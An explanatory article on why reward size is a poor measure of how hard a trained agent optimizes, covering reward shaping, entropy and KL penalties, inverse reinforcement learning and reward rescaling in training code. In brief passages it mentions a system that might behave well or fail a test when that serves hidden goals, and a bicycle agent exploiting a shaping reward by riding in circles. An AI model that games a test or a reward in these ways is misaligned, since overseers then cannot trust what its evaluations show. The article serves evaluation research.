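# Why reward magnitude is a poor proxy for how hard a trained agent optimizes

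## What it means to say an agent optimizes hard

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward for what it does, and changes its behaviour to increase that reward. Since training raises reward, people who study a trained agent often take a large reward as a sign that the agent pursues its goal hard. They infer the same from a high prediction of future reward, a confident output, or a language model's statement that it is doing its best. Each of these signals carries some information, but none alone measures how hard the agent optimizes, partly because people use "optimizes hard" for at least four different things.

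### A maze with ten forks

For example, suppose an agent is in a maze with ten forks in a row and turns left or right at each one, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 routes. Only one route ends at an exit that gives a reward of 1, and the rest give no reward.

The agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Flipping a fair coin at every fork is one policy for the maze. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, here one complete walk from entrance to exit. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) defines the return with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.99, the prize at the end of the maze is worth 0.99⁹, or about 0.91, at the first fork. Murphy adds that the factor can be 1 when the episode has a known length, as it does in the maze, so the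 rest of the example omits discounting.

A value estimate is a network's prediction of the return. V is the predicted return from a state if the agent follows its policy, and Q is the predicted return from taking a particular action in that state and following the policy afterwards. For the coin-flipper, the true V at the first fork is 1/1,024. If its first nine turns happen to be correct, the true V at the last fork is 1/2, while Q is 1 for the correct turn and 0 for the wrong one.

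Subtracting V from Q gives the advantage, which *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains as how much better an action is, on average, than one drawn from the policy. At the last fork, the correct turn has an advantage of +1/2. At the first fork, it has an advantage of only 1/1,024, because the coin-flipper will probably go wrong later anyway. Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, make actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely. A policy that always follows the rewarded route has a return about a thousand times higher than the coin-flipper's. But V and Q are both 1 at every fork along that route, so each correct turn has an advantage of zero and gives these methods nothing to learn from.

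The network outputs a raw score for each action, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Logits of 2 for left and 0 for right give left a probability of e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.88. Logits of 102 and 100 give the same probability, because only the difference between the logits matters. A difference of 4 raises left's probability to about 0.98.

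Researchers who model an agent's choices often multiply its action values by a rationality parameter, beta, and put the results into the softmax in place of logits. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses a formula of this kind. Values of 1 and 0 with a beta of 2 again give the higher-valued action a probability of 0.88, and so do values of 100 and 0 with a beta of 0.02. Knowing only that the values are large is therefore not enough to tell how strongly the agent favors the higher-valued action.

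The same terms apply to language models. *Limite 1B* (2026), the technical report on one such model, defines the state as the prompt plus the tokens (words or pieces of words) so far and the action as the next token, and it sets the discount factor to 1. The report's value functions predict the reward at the end of the answer. Writing an answer is like walking through a much larger maze, with tens of thousands of options at each step.

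### Two agents that reward ranks the wrong way round

Agent A sits in a room for ten steps. At each step it can turn left or right, and it gets a reward of 100 either way. Agent B walks through a maze and takes the rewarded route every time.

| | Agent A (room) | Agent B (maze) |
|---|---|---|
| Return | 1,000 | 1 |
| True value at the first step | 1,000 | 1 |
| Expected return of a coin-flipper in the same place | 1,000 | 1/1,024 |
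| Share of routes that pay at least as much | all | 1 in 1,024 |
| Selection, in bits | 0 | 10 |

A's return is a thousand times B's, and a perfect value estimate would show the same gap because it predicts the return. But only B's return depends on the agent's choices. A would still collect 1,000 if it chose by coin flip or always pressed the left button, while choosing by coin flip would cut B's expected return to less than a thousandth of what it was.

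The figure of 10 bits comes from a measure proposed in *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008), which takes the fraction of all outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved and computes the base-2 logarithm of its reciprocal. All outcomes in A's room are equally good, so the fraction is 1 and A scores 0 bits. MacDermott and colleagues define their measure by how well the pursuit of a utility function predicts the agent's actions, and their theorems give both agents the same scores. An agent whose choices cannot affect the utility, like A, scores zero. The highest possible score is the logarithm of the number of options, which is 10 bits for ten two-way forks, and B reaches it.

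They also prove that multiplying the utility function by a constant, or adding a constant to it, does not change the score. Suppose the designer of the maze raised the prize from 1 to a million. B would take the same ten turns as before, but its return would now exceed A's, so a ranking by return would be correct by accident.

A and B live in different environments, so their returns should not be compared. Return is a good measure for agents with the same task and reward function. If two agents walk the same maze for the same prize, and one has an expected return of 1 and the other of 0.5, the first finds the exit twice as often. It is a mistake to apply the number to another task or reward function, or to treat it as a measure of effort. B's reliability also matters, because an agent can succeed once by luck. Among a thousand coin-flippers, more likely than not at least one would reach the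 prize on its first walk and get the same return of 1 as B.

### Four meanings of the phrase

Training pressure is how strongly the training process pushed the policy towards higher reward. It describes the agent's history, and two agents with the same behaviour can have very different histories. Agent B may have learned its route over millions of practice walks, or a programmer may have typed in the ten turns. Yudkowsky makes a related point about Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer: its programmers only had to build it once, whereas the machine had to search for good moves in every game. Engineers could also train Agent A for a year with rewards of 100 a step, but every action in the room has an advantage of exactly zero, so a training method that knew the true advantages would not push the policy towards any action.

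Competence is how well an agent does what it attempts. It is easy to confuse with pursuing a goal, because a skilled agent's behavior shows its goal more clearly. The essay *Focus* distinguishes the two with a match between AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, and its stronger successor AlphaZero. AlphaGo would lose consistently, but an observer would still predict its moves best by assuming that it plays to win. If a player were bad enough, though, nobody could tell whether it was trying to win.

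Optimization strength is how far an agent's behaviour favours outcomes that rank high on a stated goal, compared with a stated baseline. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* represents the goal as a preference ordering or utility function over outcomes, and the baseline as a default distribution for what happens if the agent does nothing or takes some default action. Changing either one can change the score even if the agent's behaviour stays the same. Suppose B's route begins with a left turn. B scores 1 bit on the goal "turn left at the first fork", but 0 bits on "leave the maze after ten steps", because every route does that. If the baseline is a walker that already knows the first nine turns, B's score for reaching the prize falls from 10 bits to 1. The claim that B optimizes hard is therefore incomplete without a goal and a baseline. Reward is the obvious candidate for the goal, though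 researchers dispute whether trained agents pursue reward at all.

Willingness is readiness to use one's abilities. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness in this sense, as a "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". They suggest that task performance reflects capability more than goal-directedness.

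Two more walkers show that an agent's return doesn't reveal how much of its ability it uses. Suppose a sign at each of the ten forks points to the correct turn. Agent C can read all ten signs, but it follows only the first nine and flips a coin at the last fork. It reaches the prize half the time, for an expected return of 0.5. Agent D can read only five of the signs. It follows all five and guesses at the other forks, so it succeeds on average once in 32 walks, for an expected return of about 0.03. C earns sixteen times as much as D and also shows more optimization strength, because it follows the signs at nine forks and D does so at only five. But D follows every sign it can read, while C ignores one. To discover this, we have to find out separately which signs each agent can read.

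### Why assessors need to know which one they have measured

People who test AI systems for safety usually distinguish between capabilities and propensities. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally defines a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. A system can fail because of either. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that is good at assigning staff to tasks but has a gender or age bias, which leads it to make bad assignments even though it could make the best ones.

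Their mathematical model treats capabilities and propensities differently. More of a capability only raises the probability of success, but a propensity may need to fall within a middle band. For example, a chooser might be offered $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500. A chooser who goes by expected value takes the second option, which is worth $15 on average, against $10 for the first and $5 for the third. An overly cautious chooser takes the first, and one who is not cautious enough takes the third. Both mistakes get the same score, so the score cannot be used to tell them apart.

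Goal pursuit also seems to be desirable only up to a point, at least for the people who must live with the system. Everitt and colleagues describe excessive goal-directedness as a prerequisite for an AI to use unethical or unsafe means towards a longer-term goal. They also point out that many ethical principles depend on partial goal-directedness. For example, it is good to make money, but not by fraud. A developer who wants a useful autonomous agent may want more goal-directedness than a safety assessor does, but both need to measure it separately from skill.

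The Safety and Security chapter of the European Union's 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) has separate lists of the capabilities and propensities that providers should treat as possible sources of systemic risk. Long-horizon planning and autonomous operation are on the capabilities list. "Goal-pursuing" is on the propensities list, in the same entry as harmful resistance to goal modification and "power-seeking". According to the European Commission, the chapter is relevant only to the small number of providers of the most advanced models. For those providers, a high benchmark score provides evidence about a model's capabilities but almost none about whether it is goal-pursuing.

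The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities, makes the same point about loss of control, meaning scenarios in which AI systems operate outside human control with no clear way back. Assessors need to know both what a system could do to undermine control and "how often and why" it does so. According to the survey, the science of evaluating capabilities and propensities is not fully mature. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) identifies one obstacle, which is that an agent that fails consistently may still be pursuing the goal but lack the ability to achieve it. Good behaviour is also ambiguous, because a system with other goals may behave well, or fail a test, when that serves those goals.

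### The numbers that people misread

Reward scale is the clearest case. A designer chooses it, often for convenience, and could have set Agent A's reward to 1 per step or to a million.

Value estimates inherit that scale and also depend on other factors, such as the time remaining. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, lists confusing reward with value as the first of several practical pitfalls. In A's room the reward is 100 at every step, while the true value starts at 1,000 and falls by 100 a step as time runs out. An observer who treated value as a measure of drive would conclude that A was steadily losing interest, even if its behaviour had not changed.

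Output confidence is the probability that the softmax gives to the chosen action or token. It describes how concentrated the policy is, and a policy can be concentrated for reasons unrelated to any goal. Agent A might turn left with a probability of 0.999 in a room where left and right give the same reward, just because of how its weights were initialized. A language model can give one token almost all the probability because only that token correctly completes a half-spelled word.

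Only systems that use language can give self-reports. When a model writes that it cares about a task or is trying its hardest, the sentence is a series of actions by the policy, shaped by training like all its other actions. The report may be accurate, but to find out, an assessor has to compare it with what the model does when the task lets it try more or less hard.

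## When the size of the reward affects the learned policy

If training maximizes only the return, the overall scale of the rewards doesn't affect which policy is best. It can have a large effect if the training objective also includes a term of fixed size, such as a bonus for random behaviour. To interpret a large reward, an assessor has to know what other terms the objective included and how large they were.

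### Multiplying rewards and adding to them

The return is a sum of rewards, so multiplying every reward by a positive constant multiplies the return of every policy by the same constant. A policy that earned more than another before the change still earns more after it. The constant has to be positive because a negative constant turns the best policy into the worst, and zero makes all policies equally good.

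Adding a constant to the reward at each step is less safe. If every episode has ten steps, an extra 1 per step adds 10 to every undiscounted return and preserves the ranking of policies. In many tasks, though, the agent's actions determine when the episode ends. Suppose an agent starts near two exits. One is at least 20 steps away and gives a reward of 10, and the other is one step away and gives a reward of -5. The episode ends at an exit or after 100 steps, and there is no discounting.

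| | Original rewards | 1 added per step | 1 subtracted per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk straight to the prize | 10 | 30 | −10 |
| Wander and reach the prize on step 100 | 10 | 110 | −90 |
| Take the penalty exit at once | −5 | −4 | −6 |

With the extra point, the agent does best to delay the prize until the last possible step. The deduction makes it better to take the penalty, because the agent would now lose more points walking to the prize than the prize is worth. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the extreme case in which every step gives the same reward. If that reward is positive, the agent's task is to make the episode last as long as possible, and if it is negative, to end it quickly.

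### Potential-based shaping

A designer can change rewards much more freely if the changes cancel out along the way. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows how. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. Whenever the agent moves from s to a new state s′, the designer adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, where γ is the discount factor.

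Suppose the agent passes through states s₀, s₁ and s₂, and the episode ends in s₃. After discounting, the three added amounts are:

- γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The terms for s₁ and s₂ cancel, which leaves γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). If the designer sets the potential of every final state to zero, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends on where the agent started but not on what it did afterwards.

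Shaping therefore lowers both V(s) and Q(s,a), for every action a, by Φ(s). The advantage is the difference between the two, so it stays the same, and so does the best action. Klassen (2016), in course slides that present the paper, gets the same result by subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the Bellman equation, which relates the value of an action to the next reward and the value of the next state. Klassen adds that the shift is the same for any policy, so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal.

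As a result, values can take almost any size under the same optimal policy. In the ten-fork maze, a designer could give every fork a potential of minus one million. The first nine turns would still give no reward, because each leads to a fork with the same potential. The last turn would give 1,000,001 at the right exit and 1,000,000 everywhere else. Agent B's true value would be 1,000,001 at every fork, and it would take the same ten turns as before. The coin-flipper's expected return would be just over 1,000,000, so the ratio of B's return to the coin-flipper's would drop from 1,024 to almost exactly 1, although the difference between the two returns would not change.

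The designer could also make all of B's optimal values zero. Klassen points out that this happens if the potential of each state equals its optimal value. In the maze, the first wrong turn would then give a reward of −1 and every correct turn would give 0, so B would finish a flawless walk with a return of 0.

Extra rewards that do not cancel can change the best policy. In another of Klassen's examples, a bicycle loses 1 point per move and gets 100 points at a goal. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal. A move forward and back now earns 1 point in total, so the bicycle can collect points forever without arriving. Klassen quotes a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm that had this problem. They rewarded an agent for driving towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting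 point. In the bicycle example, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the road would also add 3 points for each move forward, but they would subtract 3 for each move back, so the round trip would lose 2 points, as it did originally.

The formula also explains why adding a constant to every reward can change the learned policy. Müller and Kudenko note that adding c to every reward is equivalent to shaping with a constant potential of c/(γ − 1), except that the potential has to be zero where the episode ends. With γ = 0.99 and c = 1, the potential is −100, so proper shaping would add 100 to the reward for the agent's final move, whereas a plain constant adds only 1. The 100 is what an endless series of 1s is worth at that discount, so it makes up for the added rewards that the agent gives up by finishing.

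Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any other kind of added reward may make a suboptimal policy look best unless the designer knows more about the environment. According to the lecture notes *Reward Shaping*, Porteus had found a similar transformation in 1975, and later work proved the converse under weaker assumptions.

Moving reward between an action's possible outcomes is also harmless, as long as the average reward and the environment stay the same. For example, if an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, a designer can give a reward of 10 in one and 0 in the other, or 5 in both. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this redistribution. They prove that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when some combination of shaping, redistribution and multiplication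 by a positive constant turns one into the other. Based on this result, they measure the distance between two reward functions by removing the effects of shaping and redistribution, dividing each function by its overall size and then comparing them. A small distance guarantees that an agent loses little by optimizing one function instead of the other, relative to the range of returns it could get.

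All these results are about which policy is best, but an agent may never find that policy. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that shaping leads to the same learning updates as starting with different Q-values. Müller and Kudenko trained agents to cross a 25-by-25 grid, with shaping that used the optimal values as potentials. The agents learned quickly when all Q-values started at zero. When the Q-values started at 1 or −1, the agents had still not settled on a good route after 100,000 steps.

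### Entropy bonuses and KL penalties

The best argument that reward size matters comes from training methods with an entropy bonus. Entropy measures how spread out a policy's probabilities are. These methods multiply the entropy by a number called the temperature and add the result to the reward, so the agent has to trade reward against randomness.

Suppose an agent has two actions, one worth g more than the other, and takes the better one with probability p. Increasing p slightly gains reward at a rate of g and loses entropy at a rate of log(p/(1 − p)), which grows as p approaches 1. The policy is best when the reward gain equals the entropy loss times the temperature T, which gives p = 1/(1 + e^(−g/T)). This is the softmax of Q/T for two actions, and the softmax is also the best policy when there are more. In tasks with several steps, the Q-values have to include future entropy bonuses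 as well as future rewards, and are called soft Q-values.

| Gap between the action values | Temperature | Probability of the better action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.525 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.731 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.99995 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.731 |

At a temperature of 1, multiplying the rewards by ten reduces how often the agent takes the worse action from more than a quarter of the time to about once in 22,000 tries. The larger reward makes the agent optimize harder by any reasonable measure.

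But the effect depends on the gap and the temperature, and an observer can't infer either from a large reward alone. Agent A gets 100 whichever way it turns, so its gap is zero. With an entropy bonus, it would choose each direction with equal probability at every step, and it would do the same if the reward were a million. Multiplying both the rewards and the temperature by ten also leaves the policy unchanged. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that shaping shifts the soft Q-values of all the actions in a state equally, so it doesn't change their probabilities. The version of the maze with values of a million would therefore produce the same behaviour as the original.

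Developers of language models often start from a reference policy, such as the model before this stage of training, and subtract a KL penalty from the reward. The penalty grows with the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives the best policy under such a penalty. The probability of each answer is proportional to its probability under the reference multiplied by exp(r/λ), where r is the reward and λ is the weight of the penalty. (Many papers write beta for this weight, but it corresponds to the inverse of the rationality parameter.) *Advantage Matching* (2026) notes that the entropy bonus is the special case in which the reference gives every action the same probability.

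For example, suppose the reference gives a good answer with a probability of 1% and a bad one with a probability of 99%. If the good answer's reward is 1 point higher and λ is 1, training to the optimum raises its probability only to 2.7%. With a gap of 10 points, it rises to 99.6%. The developer could get the same result by leaving the gap at 1 and reducing λ to 0.1. Adding 50 points to both rewards would change nothing, since it multiplies both answers' weights by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are normalized.

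*Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) states the general rule that only the ratio of the penalty weight to the reward scale affects the optimum. The paper also covers repeated training, in which each round uses the previous round's policy as its new reference. After m rounds, the policy is the same as if the developer had trained once with the original reference and a penalty m times weaker. Five rounds with small rewards can therefore produce as sharp a policy as one round with rewards five times larger.

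These formulas describe an ideal that real training only approaches. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that developers of large models sample responses and adjust the model step by step, rather than finding the exact optimum by listing every possible response.

A policy can also become concentrated without any difference in reward. If two correct answers get the same reward, the formula preserves the ratio of their probabilities under the reference, so an answer that was a thousand times likelier than the other stays that way. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) shows that a weak penalty combined with equal rewards tends to make a concentrated policy the target of training. When answers are simply right or wrong, the ideal policy would spread its probability over many right answers, but *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026)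 describes how a real network may be unable to represent that policy, and how training then drives the network towards fewer and fewer right answers as the penalty gets weaker. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards concentration to maximizing expected return, and treats the KL penalty as only counteracting it. A model may therefore give one answer almost every time even if that answer had no higher reward than the alternatives.

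### Reward scale in soft actor-critic

*Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) introduced a training method that maximizes reward plus an entropy bonus. The paper omits the temperature, which weights the bonus, from most of its equations because dividing every reward by the temperature has the same effect. An engineer who uses this version of the method therefore controls the randomness of the policy by scaling the rewards.

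Haarnoja and colleagues multiplied the reward by different factors when training a simulated walking robot called Ant. When the rewards were too small, the policy stayed nearly uniform and the robot failed to exploit them. When they were too large, the robot learned quickly at first, but its policy soon became almost deterministic, so it explored too little and got stuck with a poor way of moving. A factor in between gave the fastest learning and the best final performance. The researchers report that this factor was the only setting they had to tune, and that its best value differed between environments.

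In this experiment, larger rewards made the policy more concentrated, as the formula predicts, but beyond a certain point they also made the robot worse at its task. If optimization strength means reaching outcomes that rank high on the goal, the most concentrated policy was not the strongest optimizer. The researchers also easily removed the policy's randomness for evaluation by replacing the random choice of action with the policy's average action, which generally increased the return without any change to the reward.

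Later versions made the factor much less important. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) explains that a fixed temperature is hard to choose because the resulting entropy depends on the size of the rewards and can vary unpredictably between tasks and during training. The paper instead sets a minimum entropy and lets the algorithm adjust the temperature to meet it. If an engineer then multiplies all rewards by ten, a temperature ten times higher meets the same requirement with the same policy. *Mind Your Entropy* (2025) describes automatic adjustment as a key advance in the latest methods of this family. An assessor who knows the reward scale but not whether the temperature was fixed cannot tell if the scale had any lasting effect. Many training programs also rescale the rewards before the agent learns from them.

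### Ratios between rewards

An entropy bonus works like a second objective, so multiplying only the reward changes the balance between the two. The same thing happens in ordinary tasks with several objectives. Suppose a warehouse robot gets 1 point for each parcel it delivers and loses 20 for each collision. If it drove faster, it would deliver 15 more parcels an hour but have one more collision. Driving slowly is better because 15 is less than 20, and this is still true if the designer multiplies both rewards by a thousand. But if the designer doubles only the reward for parcels, the extra deliveries are worth 30 points and the robot should speed up.

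*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, by Mannion, Devlin and colleagues, describes a branch of reinforcement learning that uses a list of rewards, with one entry for each objective. Anyone who combines the entries into a single number has to choose weights, and those weights can determine what the agent does. A reward of 20 for one outcome is informative if the reader also knows that another outcome gets 1.

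Whether an agent should take a gamble also depends on the ratio between differences in return. Suppose an agent can have 4 points for certain or a 50% chance of 10. The gamble is worth 5 on average, so it is the better choice, and it remains so if the designer multiplies all the rewards by a thousand. If the designer instead replaces each reward with its square root, the outcomes keep their order, but the sure option is worth 2 and the gamble only about 1.6, so the agent should refuse the gamble. The gamble is worth taking whenever the difference between nothing and the sure reward is less than 50% of the difference between nothing and the larger reward. With the original rewards, it is 40%.

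### What an observer can recover from behaviour

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning infer the reward function that an agent seems to optimize from its behaviour. What they can recover depends on what they assume about how the agent chooses. Skalse and colleagues worked out the exact limits under several such assumptions, for an observer who has unlimited data and knows the environment and the discount factor. Skalse and Abate extended the analysis to observers whose assumptions are partly wrong.

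| Assumption about the agent | What the observer can recover | Can the observer recover the scale? |
|---|---|---|
| It takes only optimal actions, and each of them sometimes | Which actions are best in each state | No |
| It follows a softmax with a known temperature | The reward function, up to shaping and redistribution | Yes |
| It follows a softmax with an unknown temperature | The same, up to multiplication by a positive constant | No |

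An observer who assumes Agent B is optimal can learn from its behaviour only that its turns are the best ones. The prize could be 1 or a million, and the other exits could be worth nothing or 99% of the prize. A perfect optimizer always takes the best action, no matter how much better it is than the alternatives.

An agent's mistakes can provide information about the size of its rewards. If an agent picks one of two actions with a probability of 0.731, the log-odds are 1, so the gap between the action values equals the temperature. An observer who knows that the temperature is 1 can conclude that the gap is also 1, but an observer who doesn't know the temperature can't distinguish this agent from one whose gap and temperature are both 1,000. Skalse and colleagues find the same pattern when people judge which of two pieces of behaviour is better. Under the usual model of human error, noisy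 judgements reveal more about the reward than perfect ones, because people make more mistakes when the options are close. Skalse and colleagues warn that this relies heavily on the exact form of the noise.

Guessing the wrong temperature is a mild error. Skalse and Abate prove that it only multiplies the inferred reward function by a constant, so the observer still ranks all policies correctly. They also prove that this guarantee holds for no other kind of error in the softmax models. An observer who wrongly assumes that the agent is perfectly optimal has no such guarantee.

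Suppose a rule assigns a policy to every reward function, small changes in the reward lead to small changes in the policy, and multiplying the reward by a positive constant never changes the policy. Skalse and Abate prove that such a rule assigns the same policy to every reward function. If we shrink any reward function towards zero, the policy stays the same because only the scale is changing, but it must also approach the policy for a reward of zero everywhere. Every reward function therefore has that same policy. This means any useful model in which behaviour varies smoothly with the reward has to be sensitive to scale somewhere. But an observer who sees only the behaviour can't separate the scale from the temperature, which is a reason to prefer measures that scale doesn't affect, such as MacDermott and colleagues' goal-directedness score.

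The table also applies only to the environment in which the observer watched the agent. Skalse and Abate prove that a reward function recovered under any of these assumptions may rank policies entirely wrongly if the environment responds differently to actions or the discount factor changes. In the worst case, even a small change can be enough. For example, if an action never leads to a certain room during the observation, the observer can assign any reward to entering the room through that action without contradicting the data. If the environment then changes so that the action can lead there, this arbitrary reward can determine which policy looks best. Skalse and colleagues note that the result is weaker for simpler reward functions, because it depends on letting the reward vary with the state that an action leads to.

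## How training code rescales rewards

Many training programs rescale rewards before using them to update a network's weights. If one environment gives rewards of 1 and another gives rewards of 1,600, the two agents may still learn from the same numbers. To interpret a logged reward, an assessor has to know what the code did with it afterwards.

### From a reward to a weight update

In the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost can give 1,600 points. A program that learns Q-values processes this reward in roughly five steps:

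1. It may limit the reward to a fixed range or multiply it by a constant.
2. It adds the discounted value estimate for the next state. The sum is the target, the number that the network should have predicted.
3. It subtracts the network's prediction from the target to get the error.
4. It computes a loss from the error, often by squaring it, and then the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each weight on the loss.
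5. A procedure called the optimizer uses the gradient to change the weights.

Policy-gradient programs compute an advantage instead of an error, and many rescale it too. Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues point out in *Return-based Scaling* (2021) that a programmer could apply a scale factor to the rewards, targets, errors, losses, gradients or weight updates. In a simple program many of these choices are equivalent, but they have different effects if the code also limits the gradients or uses an optimizer that rescales them.

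### Reward clipping in DQN

DQN, which DeepMind published in 2015, learned to play many Atari games with the same training settings. Because scores differ so much between games, its code clipped every reward to the range from −1 to 1. Clipping has no effect in Pong, where every reward is already in that range, but it changes the task in Ms. Pac-Man. Eating a pellet there gives 25 points and eating a ghost gives at least 100 and sometimes 1,600. After clipping, each gives 1, so two pellets are worth twice as much as any ghost.

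Clipping changes the ratios between rewards, so the previous section's results about multiplying rewards by a constant don't apply. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) explains that an agent trained on clipped rewards learns to collect rewards often rather than to collect a large total. In the paper's Ms. Pac-Man experiments, that agent treated ghosts and pellets alike, while an agent trained on the original rewards hunted ghosts and scored higher.

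Training on the true rewards did not always lead to higher scores. In Time Pilot, the unclipped agent learned to shoot a mothership quickly, which gave many points and advanced it to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, and this safer strategy scored more over a whole game. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this partly to the discount factor of 0.99, which made both agents consider only about the next dozen seconds.

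### Rescaling that adapts during training

The agent that hunted ghosts used PopArt, which the same paper introduced to replace clipping. PopArt keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the targets. It subtracts the mean from each target, divides by the standard deviation and trains the network on the result.

These statistics change as the agent improves. Suppose the mean is 0, the standard deviation is 10 and the network's output for some state is 2, which stands for a value of 20. If the standard deviation rises to 100, the same output would stand for 200, although nothing new has happened in that state. PopArt therefore also divides the weights and bias of the last layer by 10. The output drops to 0.2, which still stands for 20.

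With the original rewards and no normalization, typical gradient sizes on 95% of the 57 games ranged over more than six orders of magnitude. Clipping reduced the range to almost four orders, and PopArt to less than two. PopArt did at least as well as clipping on 32 of the games. The median difference in score was only 0.4%, so PopArt's main benefit was letting the agent learn from the original rewards without losing performance overall.

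Schaul and colleagues later found that losses in the same set of games differed by up to ten orders of magnitude from one game to another, and could also rise or fall substantially during training. If the loss is the squared error, the errors themselves differed by up to five orders of magnitude. The differences come from the size and frequency of rewards, the episode length and the discount factor.

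Their method, return-based scaling, divides each error by a number σ computed from all the data so far:

σ² = variance of the rewards + (variance of the discount factor × average squared return)

The discount factor varies because the code sets it to zero at the end of an episode. The second term is needed in agent A's room, where every reward is 100. The variance of the rewards is zero, so a program that divided by their standard deviation would divide by zero. But A's return falls from 1,000 at the first step to 100 at the last, and the average squared return is 385,000. The discount factor is 1 for nine steps and 0 for the last, so its variance is 0.09. Multiplying the two gives σ² = 34,650, so σ is about 186.

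Schaul and colleagues rescaled the errors so that the network's predictions would stay in the original units. Under PopArt, the network's raw output is in normalized units, so a reader has to convert it back.

### Tests of reward scale

Several experiments show that the scale of rewards affects how well an agent learns. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) multiplied rewards by different constants when training agents with DDPG, a method for controlling simulated robots. Other researchers had often improved results by multiplying rewards by 0.1. On a running robot called HalfCheetah, the agent failed to learn when the factor was below 0.01, but results were inconsistent across environments and factors.

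Henderson and colleagues ran each setting only five times, and their paper shows that averages over five runs can be unreliable. They trained ten agents on HalfCheetah with another method, changing only the random seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The two groups' average learning curves differed significantly. The total failure at small factors is therefore better evidence than any modest difference between the larger factors.

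The standard code for PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, divides rewards by the standard deviation of the cumulative returns. In *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization*, Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020) found that reward scaling more than doubled the average reward on three simulated robots, Humanoid, Walker and Hopper. Scaling by a simple constant worked as well as the standard scheme.

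PPO code often also normalizes the advantages by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Hsu and colleagues found that this helped on some tasks and hurt on others. They interpret the normalization as a step size that changes during training, because the standard deviation fell quickly and then levelled off in some environments but gradually rose in others.

Experiments on Atari games provide similar evidence. In *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks*, Sullivan, Huang and Kumar (2023) added techniques to PPO from DreamerV3, a method that works on many tasks without changes to its settings. PPO with these techniques did about as well as PPO with reward clipping, and significantly better than PPO without clipping. The techniques did not improve PPO in general, which suggests that they mostly have the same effect as clipping.

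### Gradients, starting weights and Adam

The size of a new value network's first predictions depends on its random starting weights. If the returns are a thousand times larger than those predictions, the first errors and gradients are about a thousand times larger than they would be with suitably scaled rewards. A step size that suits one task can then be far too large for another.

According to van Hasselt and colleagues, updates to a network's last layer grow in proportion to the targets, but updates to the layers below grow with the square of the targets. The gradient for a lower layer is multiplied by both the error and the weights above it, and both grow with the targets. Doubling the rewards therefore doubles the updates to the last layer and quadruples the updates to the lower layers.

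Hsu and colleagues suspect that reward scaling helps PPO by matching the rewards to the network's initial value estimates. If the rewards are much larger than the estimates, the advantages early in training mostly reflect the raw rewards. Scaling changed the advantages most for the three robots that benefited most from it, which fits the hypothesis. But they did not test the hypothesis directly, for example by changing the starting weights instead of the rewards. Henderson and colleagues attribute the effect of reward scale to deep networks and gradients, and found that it changed when they added layer normalization, which rescales the numbers inside the network.

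Many training programs use Adam, an optimizer that largely cancels a constant factor in the gradients. For each weight, Adam keeps running averages of the gradient and its square, and changes the weight in proportion to the first average divided by the square root of the second. If every gradient is 100 times larger, both parts of the fraction are 100 times larger and the update stays the same, except for the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Multiplying all the advantages by 100, with no other change, would therefore produce almost the same sequence of policies.

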